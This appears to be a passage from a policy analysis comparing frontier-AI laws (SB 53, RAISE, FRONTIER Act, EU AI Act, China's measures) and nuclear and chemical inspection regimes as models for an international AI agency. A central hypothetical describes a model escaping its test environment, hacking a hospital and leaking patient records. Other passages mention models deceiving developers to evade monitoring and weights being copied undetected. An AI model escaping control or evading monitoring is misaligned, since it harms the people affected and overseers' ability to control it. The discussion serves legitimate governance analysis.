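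Governments also find it easier to agree on a narrow aim. Suppose ten governments must all accept a treaty, and each has a 90 percent chance of accepting any one topic. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept a treaty on one topic is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Adding a second topic lowers it to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Negotiators can sometimes save a broader treaty by trading concessions across topics, but few governments would trade away their rules on political speech.

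National rules on AI content differ widely. The US Constitution stops the government from banning most political speech, while Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An international agency with power over content would have to choose between these rules, and its member states might try to use it against their critics abroad. An agency that inspected only for risks from weapons and loss of control would be less useful for censorship.

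### The case against it

Critics worry that governments will neglect harms already happening. In autumn 2025, the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to accept a broad federal override of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if this meant abandoning allies who worked on other harms. Shakeel Hashim rejected the idea in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought it would confirm suspicions that safety advocates were close to the industry and leave the advocates without allies in later disputes. He preferred federal rules on frontier safety that overrode state laws only on that subject.

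Leicht had the opposite worry, expecting concern about children and jobs to overwhelm concern about frontier risk. Both worries could be right at different times. An agency with a few dozen skilled testers would have less time to test for weapons risks if it also had to check chatbots for bias. But a legislature that had just passed a law on catastrophic risk might feel less pressure to pass anything else.

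A duty limited to preventing catastrophes also suits developers if it comes with relief from other rules, because many of the lawsuits they face concern copyright, privacy and harm to children. For example, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk. The sponsors dropped this broad override when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

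The most difficult objection is that some speech is itself a catastrophic risk. If a government orders developers to make their models refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus, it is deciding what an AI may say. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by excluding information already available elsewhere in a similar form, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Political persuasion is even harder, because countries may disagree about whether a model that manipulates millions of voters is a threat to society or a campaign tool.

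### How the laws define the danger

American legislators have mostly defined catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. California's SB 53, as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

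New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's figures when it amended the law. The New York State Senate text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as California's law does. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers but also covers help with cyber weapons. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and therefore most military use.

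The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

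| Text | Which models | Which dangers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same figures, with cyber weapons added |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
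| White House Accord | The signatories' models, with no threshold | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China | Banned content, including political content, as well as discrimination and privacy violations |

The American definitions are easier to apply because a court can count deaths, but they exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate scams over a year, the losses would reach $2 billion without any single incident coming close to the threshold. A European regulator could treat the same scams as a systemic risk. That flexibility means a developer cannot be sure in advance what the regulator will count. The Code of Practice reduces the uncertainty by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons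 of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is close to the kind of question that OpenAI's founders wanted to leave to individual countries.

### China's review of public services

China does not separate catastrophic risk from speech in the same way. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect providers, who must explain where their training data came from, how workers labelled it and how their algorithms work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has used this mandatory inspection widely and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

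A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first of which are threats to state power and other violations of core socialist values. In one part of the test, staff ask the model at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything.

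The Chinese review shows that a government can make inspection a condition of selling AI to the public. However, the measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in China, so a dangerous model in testing could escape review. Chinese officials do recognise other dangers, and a non-binding framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons. A shared agency could build on that common ground, but it would have to keep its inspections separate from the Chinese content tests, or American developers would have good reason to refuse it entry.

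### A break-in at a hospital

A hypothetical incident shows why these definitions matter. A Californian developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and is testing its hacking skills in what the staff believe is a sealed environment. The model escapes, breaks into a hospital's computers and puts 40,000 patient records on a public website. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $30 million.

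If the hospital is also in California, the developer may not have to report anything under SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the $30 million in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The model would have to break into 34 such hospitals in one incident to exceed that amount. The developer would also have to report the break-in if the model had deceived the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a model can escape through a security gap without deceiving anyone.

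Ordinary laws still apply, but they mostly concern the hospital. Under federal health privacy law, the hospital must notify its patients and the health department of the break-in within 60 days, and the department can investigate how it protected their records. The department usually cannot investigate a developer that was not handling records for the hospital. The FBI could investigate the break-in as a crime, though the main federal hacking law requires someone to have intended the access. California's attorney general could subpoena the developer under general laws on public nuisance and deception, as Attorney General Rob Bonta did with OpenAI.

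Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident to the Under Secretary, because the bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. If the company were large enough to need a licensed auditor, the auditor could investigate too. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, described a similar event in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. She said that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary would have to judge what the model might do next as well as what it had done.

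If the hospital is in Munich, the exposure of patient records probably counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, whose definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have five days to file a first report if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers would argue about whether the exemption for models in testing applies, but under the interpretation a Commission official gave in October, the Act would apply once the escaped model had affected the EU market. German data protection officials could also examine the hospital's security.

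| Rule | Does it cover the break-in? | Who could inspect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no duty to report | The attorney general, mainly through general laws |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably the same as SB 53 | New York's attorney general, if the case affected New York |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, as a loss of control | A licensed auditor, if the company is large enough |
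| EU AI Act | Probably, if the hospital is in the EU | The European Commission |
| White House Accord | Yes, as hacking | The company's own auditor |
| China's generative AI measures | No, because the model is not a public service in China | Nobody under these measures |

The agency OpenAI proposed could reasonably take this case or decline it. The loss of patient records is a matter for national privacy law. An agency concerned with existential risk would most want to know about the escape, because a more capable model might do the same to a power grid or a laboratory. An agency with a narrow remit would therefore need the right to investigate warning signs, including those that do little damage. The FRONTIER Act covers such warning signs better than SB 53 because it makes developers report a loss of control before anyone is hurt. National authorities could then handle the loss of records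 while the agency investigated the escape.

### Nuclear inspection and state consent

OpenAI's founders chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each government declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits.

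A company that runs a nuclear reactor cannot turn away international inspectors, because its government has agreed by treaty to admit them. Inspection can therefore be mandatory for a company and still depend on its government's consent. The government may withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice.

The treaty does not require the countries that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept full safeguards, and they decide for themselves which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same exemption for the leading powers would miss nearly all frontier developers, because most are in the United States or China. To cover those developers, the agency would need both countries to accept much more inspection than they ever accepted from the IAEA.

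Iraq exposed a different weakness in nuclear inspections, which before 1991 mostly covered material that a country had declared. Iraq passed these inspections, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly.

IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. But adopting the Protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally until 2021.

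AI evaluators who test only the models a developer shows them are in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before 1991. To find a secret training run, they would need something like the Protocol's wider declarations and short-notice visits.

If a country refuses an inspection, the IAEA cannot force its way in. Its board can declare that the country has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. The following year, the IAEA demanded to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After a decade of negotiations and partial freezes, it expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.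 The inspectors had measured correctly and warned the world early, but other governments could not make North Korea comply.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any site on the other's territory, including private companies. The accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 countries, vote against it within 12 hours. Otherwise, inspectors can arrive at short notice.

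The convention also protects secrets in ways that an AI agency could copy. Under managed access, the host can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they choose. The host must still try to address the suspicion in some other way. At a frontier developer, inspectors could run an agreed test on a model without copying its weights, or see the logs of one training run but not the company's other projects.

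By 2025, no country had used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned of a site, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and may face a demand for inspection in return. A 1998 US law also weakened the right by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president could easily give the same reason for refusing an inspection of a frontier developer's data centre. The right may still deter some cheating, but evidence of that is hard to get.

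### What could inspectors measure?

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb, and designs its inspections to detect whether that much has gone missing. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because only a few companies can make the advanced chips that supply it.

A rough calculation shows what the American threshold means in chips. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer uses 40 percent of its capacity, it contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

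10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. That much power is visible to an electricity company, but many factories use as much, so inspectors would also need records of where the chips went.

Those records can be unreliable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. On November 16, the US Commerce Department also issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, where an inspector who counted every chip in China would miss them.

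Counting operations also becomes less informative as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is well below the American threshold and barely above the European one. The U.S. House bill would let officials raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

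Inspectors have little to count once a model has been trained. Someone can copy a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, onto a one-terabyte drive and leave the original intact. Seals and cameras, which might reveal that plutonium is missing, would not reveal the copy. An agency could use chip records to decide where to look for large training runs, but it would still need evaluators inside the developer to find out what the models can do.

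### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. This first step is much smaller than inspection, but it involves the two countries whose consent matters most. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI.

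The channel could help in a version of the hospital case where an American model breaks into a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and they could not question the developer's staff in California. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche making this point about attacks on infrastructure. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, urges both governments to get used to talking before an emergency.

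Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would have brought the dialogue closer to inspection. Afterwards he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. On November 20, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

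Neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other's inspectors in. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Nuclear inspections also took a long time to agree. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty letting each side inspect the other's missile sites until 1987. There may not be 24 years to wait with AI, but agreeing on the definition of an incident would be a practical next step, because neither country would have to reveal a model to the other.

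### Federal override of state laws

In the United States, the argument over dividing authority is about when federal law should override state law (preemption). The first attempts at preemption were broad. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

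Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president cannot erase state laws by executive order. But states can change course under pressure before a court rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

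Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, says that conflicting state laws are especially costly for small businesses, citing laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed for those checks. His argument is strong for rules that apply to every website but much weaker for laws on catastrophic risk, because the heaviest duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, and the three laws are already similar. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

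An override would stop states from making up for a weak federal law. Fiefia objected to the three-year override in the June draft, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In a letter that month, 203 state legislators also warned that technology companies would use the override to challenge other state laws in court.

The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower range of state laws, but with no end date. It would stop states from placing additional duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so a similar case could probably go ahead. However, California could not require its own report of the hospital break-in.

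The bill's ban on state rules also covers more developers than its duties do. The duties start at 10²⁶ operations, while the ban applies to "artificial intelligence developers", which the bill defines without a threshold. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the federal law would not require an audit and might stop a state from requiring one. A court could read the ban more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI", but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the ban to developers that have duties under the bill.

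On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed to turn the override into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This resembles what Amodei has asked for. States and the federal government would then share responsibility for catastrophic risk instead of dividing subjects between them. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which will not always be obvious. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by applying both duties whenever a company can obey both.

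Trahan's co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republican senators would have to support the new version. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.
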